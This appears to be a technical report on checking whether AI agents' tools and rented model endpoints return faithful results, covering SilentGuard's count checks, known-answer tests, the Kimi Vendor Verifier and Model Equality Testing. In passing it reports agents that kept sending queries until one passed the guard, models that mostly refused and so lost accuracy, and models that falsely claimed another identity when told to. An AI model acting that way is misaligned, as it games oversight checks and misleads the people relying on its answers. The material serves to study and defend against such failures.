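SilentGuard has two simpler checks for a service that ignores a filter. The *parameter check* rejects any parameter name in a request that isn't on the provider's published list. The *value-swap check* resends the request with a different value for one filter. For example, if the counts for 2024 and 2025 are identical, the service has probably ignored the year.

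Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistakes to 15 public APIs, most of them scientific databases, to see how often such checks would matter. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. When asked for an oversized page, 6 of the 14 APIs that could be tested cut it short without returning an error. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults. The survey did not measure how often agents make such mistakes.

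The value-swap check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. For typos in a value, either that check or the count rule caught all 15 cases and flagged none of the correctly spelled versions.

The researchers also ran agents on nine of these APIs after changing one filter name in the documentation. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. With the parameter check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong and 70.8% were correct. With the value-swap check alone, 17.8% were wrong, but only 25.7% were correct. The parameter check produces more correct answers because it stops the request early and returns the list of allowed names, which the agent can often use to correct its request. The value-swap check only shows that the filter had no effect.

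Some APIs put their filters inside a search phrase, where the parameter check can't inspect them. On the gene database of NCBI, a US government institute, 57% of answers were still wrong with all of SilentGuard's checks running, compared with 6% or less on APIs with ordinary parameters. The parameter check also misses badly formatted values if the parameter name is valid. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with only the parameter check running. The full system cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

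These checks also cannot detect whether the agent asked the right question. Dip and colleagues applied the count rule to each agent's final query for 60 wrong answers from this study and found that it would have caught 8. In 38 cases, the service's counts added up because the agent had written a valid query for a different question.

### Rules learned from past responses

Many requests, such as looking up the price of one contract, have no "not B" counterpart whose result can be added to theirs. For these, the program that Panthi and Abdelfattah used to flag suspicious results learns its rules from responses recorded while the tools were working. They call these rules outcome contracts.

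The program looks for a few kinds of simple regularity, such as which fields a response contains and their types, which fields repeat something from the request, which categories occur, and which of two dates comes first. It accepts a rule only if every recorded response obeys it and there are enough responses. It needs three responses to accept that a price is always positive, and four to accept a fixed linear relation between two fields. From 400 fault-free workflows, it derived 15,041 rules within seconds, without calling a model.

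On ToolMaze, the benchmark with the negative prices and misplaced weather reports, the rules flagged 79.6% of wrong results and 1.39% of correct ones. Even at that low rate, false alarms accumulate over a long task. In a separate set of 114 fault-free runs, 14 had at least one false alarm.

Those faults suit this kind of rule, so Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried faults modelled on the incidents Wu had recorded in a personal assistant. These were written without knowledge of the rules, and detection fell to about 46%. The program caught 83% of the faults that changed a structured value but only 22% of those hidden inside plausible text, and it missed every truncated result. *AGORA* (2023), an earlier system that learned rules from API traffic, caught about 6 in 10 planted errors.

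Learned rules are nearly useless for detecting wrong counts, because a wrong count is still a positive whole number in the right field. When Dip and colleagues tried learned rules on their own set of faults, the rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

### Warning the agent or withholding the value

When a check fails, the harness can tell the agent or withhold the value. Dip and colleagues compared these options on tasks where the agent had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. They planted one of six faults in the catalogue's server, such as dropping the last filter, and the fault repeated on every call. The server returned only a count, so the agent couldn't inspect the records.

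The table gives the percentage of faulted runs that ended in a wrong count.

| What the harness did | Seven open-weight models (mean) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warned the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withheld the value | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

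A warning barely helped the open-weight models, even though they noticed it. In a similar test with an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence dropped from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem but still gave a number. Adding permission to say that the count could not be determined helped a lot, but wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

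Telling agents that tools can fail and that they could decline to answer did not help when they had no check results, and they were wrong 73.3% of the time. To isolate the effect of evidence, a second model judged each result. When the judge saw only the request and the reply, 70.8% of answers were wrong, even though the harness blocked every result the judge flagged. When the judge also saw counts from extra queries, blocking reduced this to 6.1%. When the judge had the same evidence but its verdict was only passed to the agent as advice, 71.2% were wrong. Reducing errors therefore required both evidence from extra queries and something other than the agent to act on it.

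SilentGuard repeats a failed request once and, if it fails again, removes the count from the reply. It then tells the agent to try another query or answer that the count can't be determined, so the 1.7% reflects the agent's permission to give that answer as well as the enforcement of the check. Any count the agent reports must have passed the check and come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in the run. Otherwise, the agent could check an easier question and report that answer. After two rejected answers, the harness itself replies that the count is unknown.

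Hiding the failed number matters too. In a version that left it visible but still accepted only checked counts, the open-weight models were wrong in 8.8% of runs and the GPT-5.6 models in 33.9%. About half of the open-weight models' errors came from agents that kept sending new queries until one passed.

The GPT-5.6 results don't support the idea that stronger models make enforcement unnecessary. Sol was fooled most easily without a guard and responded most to a warning, while Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without. Warnings also lowered the three models' accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, whereas withholding raised it to 98.1%. The researchers had only answer counts for these runs, so they couldn't investigate why. When they told the models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped to 20.4%, apparently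 because the models mostly refused to answer.

### The price of withholding

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by not answering. For the open-weight models, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended with the count unknown. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one fault, in which the server ignored the word "not". That fault usually left the agent's count correct but broke the queries that the harness used to check it. Under the other faults, the agent's count was seldom correct in the first place.

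Accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9% with SilentGuard, so how many answers are lost depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of requests hit one of these faults, agents without a guard answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. Agents with SilentGuard answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong.

These figures apply to faults the count rule was meant to catch. After fixing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. Every remaining wrong answer came from a fault the check couldn't detect.

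The count rule tests whether B and "not B" divide A into two parts, but it can't test whether the service applies the auditor's definition of B. Suppose a filter for the supplier Acme also matches Acme Paving. The service reports 60 contracts for Acme instead of 45, and 60 for all other suppliers instead of 75. The total is still 120, so the service passes. A service built to keep its false answers consistent also passes. The full check caught 2.8% of such answers, and the auditor would need an independent source to catch the rest.

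On the new faults, withholding answers prevented about 37 wrong answers per 100 runs and lost about 20 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. That is surely true of an audit report. When the tasks asked for a list of records instead of a count, the harness withheld many correct lists, so a wrong answer had to do about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one did good for withholding to be worthwhile. Lists are also harder to check, because the harness can test whether each returned record meets the filter but can't run that test on records missing from the list.

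The harness can also try to work out the right count another way instead of withholding it. This *automatic repair* did very well on the original six faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the six new faults, it produced more correct counts than withholding did (79 versus 41), but also more wrong ones (102 versus 53). The harness had marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. An auditor could not tell these from the correct ones, and would probably trust them more than an unchecked number.

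### When to send the request again

Some faults disappear by themselves, so repeating the call can fix them. *Blind retry* sends every call twice and keeps the second reply without checking the first. On ToolMaze tasks where the fault affected only the first call to a tool, agents with blind retry succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. Dip and colleagues had predicted that SilentGuard would beat blind retry on these tasks or trail it by at most two points. SilentGuard relied entirely on learned rules on this benchmark, and it repeats a call only when the result breaks a rule, so it never retried calls whose faults its rules missed.

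Blind retry does little about persistent faults. On ToolMaze's permanent faults, it raised success only from 25.6% to 27.0%. In the counting tasks, 74.4% of answers were wrong with retry and 74.0% without it, because a service that ignores a filter will ignore it again.

Blind retry is also dangerous when a request changes something. In the ToolMaze runs, it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard. The auditor's agent can safely search the contracts twice, but if it ever pays a supplier and doubts the reply, the harness should check whether the payment went through before sending another.

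## Testing with questions whose answers are known

A database filter for Acme that also returns Acme Paving's contracts can pass every check on counts. The auditor can still catch the error by counting Acme's contracts in the paper files, finding 45, and comparing that with the database's count. This is a *known-answer test*, a request whose right answer the tester already has. These tests take more work to prepare than the count rule because someone has to establish the answer first. But they also work on rented models, whose answers fit few rules that a program could check.

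The auditor first collects requests and confirms their answers by hand. The harness mixes these requests into the agent's ordinary traffic, in the same format and from the same account, and a program compares each reply with the stored answer. The auditor also runs the set a few times while the component is working well to measure its normal failure rate, and uses that rate to set the alarm threshold.

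One confirmed mismatch in a contract price from a database is enough to raise an alarm. A rented model makes occasional mistakes even when it is working normally, so its alarm needs a threshold. If the model normally gets 2% of the questions wrong, an alarm set at five or more errors in a batch of 100 will go off in about 5% of batches even though nothing has changed, and an alarm set at six or more will go off in about 1.5%. If the model weakens and gets 8% wrong, the higher threshold will still detect the change in about 82% of batches.

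### Choosing questions and keeping them fresh

A test can reveal a fault only if it creates the conditions in which the fault occurs. A cap of 100 rows shows up only on a query with more than 100 matches, and an ignored date filter shows up only if other years also contain matching contracts. Likewise, if the agent sends 200-page contracts to the rented model, one-line test questions will miss any fault that appears only with long inputs.

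Hard general-knowledge questions may be a poor choice. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven endpoints for a DeepSeek model departed from the official one. The departures had little detectable association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The endpoint with the most extreme departures did badly on long programming tasks. Its pass rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model's output to 13.6% on the quarter with the most. This is only a hint that long tasks are more sensitive to such departures, because long tasks are probably harder on any endpoint and the gap between this endpoint and the comparison endpoint did not widen steadily.

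Right answers can also change. When the city amends a contract, the price stored as the correct answer becomes wrong, and a database that works properly starts to fail the test. Contracts from closed years are safer to use, but the auditor should still recheck them now and then.

Leaked test questions are hard to notice. The provider receives every test question, and published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well on them even if their general ability has dropped. The auditor can avoid this by writing new fictional contracts for each test, with different names, dates and amounts, since whoever writes a contract knows its terms. The auditor can also hold some questions back. If the service scores much higher on the old questions than on unused ones of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked. When replacing questions, the auditor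 should run both sets together for a while, because harder questions and a weaker model both lower scores. None of this prevents a provider from recognizing tests by their style.

### How many tests it takes to hit a fault

Let p be the share of requests that get a bad response, and q the chance that a test question exposes the fault when its response is bad. One test then hits the fault with probability pq and misses it with probability 1 − pq. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − pq)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

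1 − (1 − pq)^n.

For a 95% chance of a hit, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − pq), which is roughly 3/(pq) when pq is small. The table uses the early average rate and the worst hourly rate from the Claude routing error of August 2025.

| Share of bad responses | Tests needed if every bad response shows (q = 1) | Tests needed if one in four shows (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18 | 74 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 1,497 |

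If an agent sends 1,000 requests a day and 5% of them are tests, it takes about nine hours to send 18 tests and more than a week to send 373.

The formula also assumes that the tester can tell when a test has hit the fault. If a healthy model gets 2% of the questions wrong, 373 tests will produce about seven errors even without a fault, and a fault on 0.8% of requests adds only about three. A healthy model could easily make ten errors by chance, so the tester couldn't tell whether there was a fault. To find rare gross faults, the tester needs questions so easy that a healthy model practically never misses them.

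### What sticky routing does to the count

Sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on one server, breaks the independence that the formula assumes. With it, 373 questions in a single conversation have only a 0.8% chance of hitting the fault. Spreading them over 37 conversations raises the chance to about 26%, and reaching 95% takes 373 separate conversations. If the provider assigns servers by account or region, even new conversations don't help, and the results apply only to the account that sent the questions, which is a good reason to test from the agent's own account.

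When test questions come in groups, answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so the score can be less precise than one from the same number of independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for this when calculating the standard error, the usual measure of how far a score may be off by chance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, which makes the test about as informative as roughly 1,030 independent questions.

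Stickiness can also help the auditor, because if a whole conversation runs on one server, the auditor can ask a few easy questions at the start of a real job to test the server that will do the work.

### Measuring a small decline

A drop of a few percentage points in general quality leaves no single telltale answer, so the tester has to compare two scores. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, and the tester asks a fresh set of questions in each period. The number of questions needed per period is

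n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and the middle term is the random variation of the two scores. This version of the test flags changes in either direction. A test for declines alone replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 1,400 questions per period. Smaller declines take many more questions to detect, and a drop of 1.5 points would take about 6,700 per period with the two-way test.

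Asking the same questions in both periods reduces the number needed, because one set can no longer be harder than the other by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally, since they add statistical power without extra data. For answers scored right or wrong, the method is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the service hasn't changed, the two directions are equally likely.

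If a share d of the answers change between right and wrong from one period to the next, detecting a three-point drop in accuracy with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.03² questions. The tester needs about 870 questions if 10% of answers change and 435 if 5% do. With 870 questions and 87 changes, a three-point drop means that about 57 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 57 or more of the 87 would be for the worse only about 0.3% of the time. If the answers in the two periods were independent, about 20% would change, and asking the same questions in both periods would not reduce the number of questions needed.

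Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of the test to *quantization*, storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. They ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. Harmless changes, such as rerunning the model or moving it to other chips, flipped 1.3 to 2.8% of the results, so a few flips don't show that a model has got worse. Quantizing the weights to four bits flipped 12.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

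The flip rate alone doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy. Another setup kept the original weights but stored the KV cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, at 8-bit precision. It flipped 9.0% of results and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. The paired test detected that loss easily, with a standard error of 0.19 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated would have raised the standard error to about 0.44 points and left the result in doubt. Kübler and colleagues also flagged a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model, but that finding is less secure because they raised an alarm if any of three tests gave a p-value below 5%, which allows a false alarm rate of up to 15%.

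They then shortened a test by dropping questions that hardly ever flip. They ran the healthy model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, with some randomness in its answers. The result never changed for 5,604 questions. Dropping those nearly halved the set but kept 86% of the flips caused by one quantized version and 89% of those caused by another. The remaining borderline questions are useful for detecting a small decline. They are poorly suited to detecting gross faults, because the dropped questions include the easy ones that a healthy model always gets right, so an auditor who wants to detect both needs two sets.

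The main experiments also used a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the answers. Most endpoints that agents use draw tokens at random, which adds flips and reduces the benefit of pairing. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example with evenly spread question difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against reducing the randomness just to get steadier scores. If auditors did so, they would also be testing the model at a setting the agent doesn't use.

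Errors in these calculations mostly produce false alarms. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A tester who relied on those standard errors and aimed for a 5% false alarm rate would actually get a rate of about 24 to 43%.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

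The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can run them and sell access. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* described performance as inconsistent across these vendors and hard for customers to check. In April 2026, alongside Kimi K2.6, the company released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a broader set of known-answer tests that uses Moonshot's own API as the reference.

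Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong settings. The company first made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is, and a top-p of 0.95 limits that choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The API also checks that the calling program passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Subtler differences remained. On one public benchmark, third-party endpoints scored very differently from the official one, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread.

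The verifier has six parts, counting the check of settings that a vendor must pass before the rest begin.

| Test | What it exposes | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | An endpoint that doesn't enforce the required settings | All checks must pass |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | A broken image pipeline, within five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision (questions about varied images) | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
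| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | KV cache bugs and quantization damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong form | Compared request by request |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | Failures in complete agent work | Not released, because it needs a special test environment |

The mathematics test is a good example of choosing a question that can expose a particular fault. The model may write up to 98,304 tokens per answer, so an error that builds up slowly has time to appear, and the official score is so close to 100 that a real drop should be easy to see. The test averages the scores from 32 attempts at each of the 2025 competition's 30 problems. Because the 960 answers cover so few problems, they are much better evidence of how this endpoint performs on these problems than of how it performs in mathematics generally.

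The tool-call test replays recorded conversations and checks whether the vendor's endpoint calls a tool where the official API did. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of this test with 2,000 published conversations, describes two main measures. *Trigger similarity* is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official API also made) and R is recall (the share of the official API's tool calls that the vendor also made). *Schema accuracy* is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the tool's published format.

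The rough pass mark for trigger similarity is only 0.73, probably because a model that samples at random doesn't always make the same decision twice. Trigger similarity measures agreement with the official API, so an endpoint would lose points for making a better decision.

A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That is practical for a company choosing a vendor or launching a new endpoint, but too slow to catch a fault that lasts an hour. The questions are also public, and Wu and colleagues note that a vendor could recognize a fixed set.

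### A failed test with sound weights

Moonshot AI's announcement gives no scores for individual vendors, but one published case shows that the gap can be large and that its cause may be unrelated to the model's weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official scores with vLLM, a free program that many companies use to run models. The engineer used an earlier version of the tool-call test, with 4,000 requests. The model made 1,286 tool calls through the official API, all valid, but only 248 on vLLM, of which 218 were valid.

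A customer who saw only those numbers might well accuse the vendor of serving a cheaper model. The engineer assembled the model's input by hand and sent it through a lower-level interface, and most of the failures disappeared. The fault was in the *chat template*, the rules that turn a conversation into the text the model reads. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the template settings that the model's files declared. It therefore dropped an undeclared setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's reply. Without that marker, the model continued the conversation in plain text and called no tools.

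There were two smaller faults. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template printed the list's code notation in the conversation. The second fault was in the parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's text. It required labels such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", especially if older messages used that style. The parser then crashed and discarded a usable call. Moonshot AI's own API avoids this by relabelling the older messages before passing them to the model.

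After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Trigger similarity reached 0.84, above the 0.73 that EvalScope gives for a later model's questions. But about a quarter of the calls were still invalid, some because the model called tools that were no longer available. The official API blocks such calls with a component that lets the model write a tool's name only if that tool is available. An endpoint can therefore pass on trigger similarity and still be much worse than the original. Some of what customers experience as the model's quality comes from the software around it.

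A tester should save the raw reply as well as the score, because the reply can help show which component failed. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2*, which covers a program for running models, sorts failures by what the reply looks like. If the model's internal notation for a tool call appears in the visible text, the parser is the likely cause. A readable reply that doesn't do what the task required suggests a problem with the model or the engine running it, and a timeout suggests a problem with the deployment. Some failures stay unassigned until somebody looks at the details.

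### Planted tasks and earned trust

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem around 2000, when projects such as SETI@home began sending pieces of large calculations to strangers' home computers. Some participants might return made-up results, and repeating all the work to check for this would cancel the benefit of handing it out.

In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed planting tasks with known answers, which they called ringers. Suppose a participant has to run a million inputs through a formula and report any whose output is on a given list. The organizer secretly picks ten of those inputs, computes their outputs and adds them to the list. An honest participant will report all ten. Someone who skips half the inputs has a one-in-two chance of finding each, and so about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding all ten. The participant can't easily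 work backwards from an output to its input, so the planted entries look like the others. The auditor could plant fictional contracts in the same way, if they are realistic enough.

Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, asked how far to trust a participant that has passed k such spot checks. A journal article, *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems* (2002), followed. Assume that at most a share f of participants are bad, that a bad one gives wrong results at a constant rate s, and that the organizer permanently excludes anyone who fails. A bad participant passes k checks with probability (1 − s)^k. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next result from a participant with k passes is wrong equals

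s f (1 − s)^k / [(1 − f) + f (1 − s)^k].

Nobody knows s, so Sarmenta took the worst case. A participant that cheats all the time is soon caught, and one that hardly ever cheats does little damage. The most harmful rate is about one wrong result in k + 1, which gives

trust after k passed checks ≥ 1 − [f / (1 − f)] × 1/(ke), where e ≈ 2.718.

If excluded participants can return under new names, Sarmenta estimates trust as 1 − f/k. This formula held up in simulations but lacks the guarantee of the first one. With f at 20%, six passed checks give a trust of 96.7%, and 200 give 99.9%. With permanent exclusion, 92 checks are enough for 99.9%. Trust grows slowly in both cases because halving the remaining doubt takes twice as many checks.

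Checking takes less work than repeating every task. If one task in ten is a check, the total work rises by 11%. To reach very low error rates, Sarmenta gave a task to more participants until their combined trust was high enough. *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* simulated this method in a system with 20% bad participants. It kept errors to one in a million with about three times the original work, whereas majority voting alone would have needed more than 32 times.

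An auditor should probably use the more cautious 1 − f/k, because a provider can change the servers behind an endpoint at any time, much like a participant who returns under a new name. Even this formula may overstate the endpoint's reliability, because its result of 99.9% after 200 passes depends on the assumption that four in five providers never fail, which the auditor has no data to support. Without that assumption, the auditor can conclude from 200 straight passes only that the endpoint fails at most 1.5% of such tests, at 95% confidence.

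The formulas also treat the rate of wrong results as constant. Claude's routing error began on 5 August, so passes in July would have given no evidence about it, however many there were. The simplest remedy is to count only recent passes, so the auditor has to keep testing to maintain the same level of trust.

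## Comparing a model endpoint with a trusted copy

A known-answer test reduces each reply to right or wrong, so the auditor needs many questions to detect a slightly weakened model. With a trusted copy of the model, the auditor can also compare the wording of the replies. A quantized or substituted model usually has slightly different word probabilities, even where its answers are correct.

If the rented model is open-weight, the city can run its own copy as a reference. For a closed model such as Claude, the only reference is the developer's official endpoint. Comparing results with that endpoint can reveal whether a reseller has degraded or biased them, but not whether the developer has.

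### Why honest endpoints give different answers

Sending one request to both models and looking for a difference isn't enough, because a healthy model seldom gives the same long answer twice. Most of the variation comes from random sampling, which a temperature of zero switches off. Even at that setting, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) never got an exact match when they sent 100 requests to commercial services and to their own copies of two open-weight models (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

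The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of a model's additions depends on the chip, the software and the *batch*, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together. Other customers' requests can therefore change the answer the auditor gets.

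*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of batching on five open-weight models at temperature zero. Changing the batch changed the chosen token at 0.3 to 1.3% of steps, mostly where the top two candidates were nearly tied. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%. If these changes were independent, a 500-token answer would have about a 91% chance of containing at least one. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one change can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

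The tester therefore has to compare how often each model gives various answers, which takes repeated requests and a statistical test.

### Model Equality Testing step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for a user who sees only text. In their main experiments, they had the trusted copy and the model under test continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. They collected 250 continuations from each model, an average of ten per fragment, at a temperature of 1 and with at most 50 tokens per continuation.

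The next step is to measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The *Hamming kernel* does this by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If each word counts as one token, "snow plough" and "snow blower" score 1 because they share the first word.

The test then combines these scores into the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers:

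distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance will be close to zero. Suppose the auditor asks each model three times to say in two words what the city bought for the winter.

| Trusted copy | Endpoint |
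|---|---|
| snow plough | road salt |
| snow plough | road salt |
| snow blower | road plough |

The trusted copy's answers form three pairs, with similarities of 2, 1 and 1, which average 4/3. The endpoint's answers also average 4/3. Of the nine pairs that take one answer from each side, only two share a word in the same position, so their average similarity is 2/9. The distance is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/9 = 20/9, or about 2.2.

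A *permutation test* shows whether chance could easily produce a distance that large. The auditor pools all six answers, labels three of them "trusted copy" in each of the 20 possible ways, and recalculates the distance each time. Only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a distance of 2.2, and the next largest is 1.1. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is too high to reject equality at the usual 5% level. Three answers from each side can never give a lower p-value, but four from each side could give one of 2/70, or 2.9%. With 250 per side there are too many splits to list, so a program shuffles the labels at random several hundred times.

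The Hamming kernel compares texts one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model gives "snow plough" and "road salt" equally often, while another gives "snow salt" and "road plough" equally often. They never give the same answer, but each word is as common in each position for both models, so the true distance under this kernel is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because stricter kernels need more data. A kernel that counts only identical answers, for example, finds few matches among long texts.

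### Results in simulations and in the 2024 audit

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. The altered models in these trials included quantized models and models with a *watermark*, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text. The test could also detect light fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and a wrong temperature. It detected swaps between unrelated models every time but was less reliable for pairs within the Llama family.

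In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve four Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. To allow for harmless differences in precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The four from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

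These results may no longer hold, since the models are old and the providers have had more than two years to change their software. But they show that undisclosed differences were common among well-known companies, and some were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

### Conflicting results on quantized models

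Cai and colleagues also used 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token answers and a temperature of 1, but their results were much less encouraging. For smaller models quantized to 8 bits, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the level expected from false alarms alone.

The two papers conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because the 77.4% is a median over several alterations and models of different sizes, while the result below 20% covers only 8-bit quantization of small models. Gao and colleagues' own breakdown shows the same weakness.

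| Model | Power against 4-bit quantization | Power against 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

Small models such as Llama-3 8B are not always hard to test, but the tester can't assume that a result for one model applies to its successor. Prompts matter just as much. For Llama-3 8B at 8 bits, the test's power was 100% with French or Spanish prompts and 11% with English ones.

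Many endpoints return plain text without marking where each token begins, so the tester has to compare characters instead of tokens. Comparing characters cut the test's power to detect the same 8-bit model from 79% to 30%. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50 increased power to 96%, and an audit would still have cost less than $5. An auditor with an open-weight model can measure power directly by quantizing the trusted copy and checking how often the test flags it on the city's own prompts.

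Cai and colleagues also warn that the test can flag an honest provider whose software merely works differently. They cite the large distances for Together AI in the earlier paper, but its endpoints passed that paper's test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. The equality test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every character one place to the left, so hardly any matched the reference. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged 21% of trials.

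### Text classifiers and asking the model its name

A *text classifier* is a program trained on labelled examples, here to recognize which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and models of different sizes from the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its own 8-bit version, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

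The equality test can detect 8-bit quantization in a 70B Llama model when a classifier can't, probably because the test pools hundreds of answers while the classifier classifies one text at a time. A slight preference for certain words can't be seen in one answer but can show up in the average of 250.

An auditor learns even less by asking the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several models such questions 500 times each. The models could name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of attempts to learn their size or precision succeeded, and some of the answers were invented. A provider can also change the name a model gives by adding one line to the system prompt. When the researchers told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, the models usually answered that they were, although one sometimes answered that Mistral AI had trained it.

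### Ranking each answer among the trusted copy's answers

The *rank-based uniformity test* by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. But the tester must run the trusted copy locally and read the probabilities it gives to possible tokens, which limits the test to open-weight models.

The researchers sent 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations to the endpoint once each, and to the trusted copy 100 times each. The trusted copy scored every answer. At each position, it ranked all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score was the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer containing only top-ranked tokens scores 0, while one with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores about 0.27.

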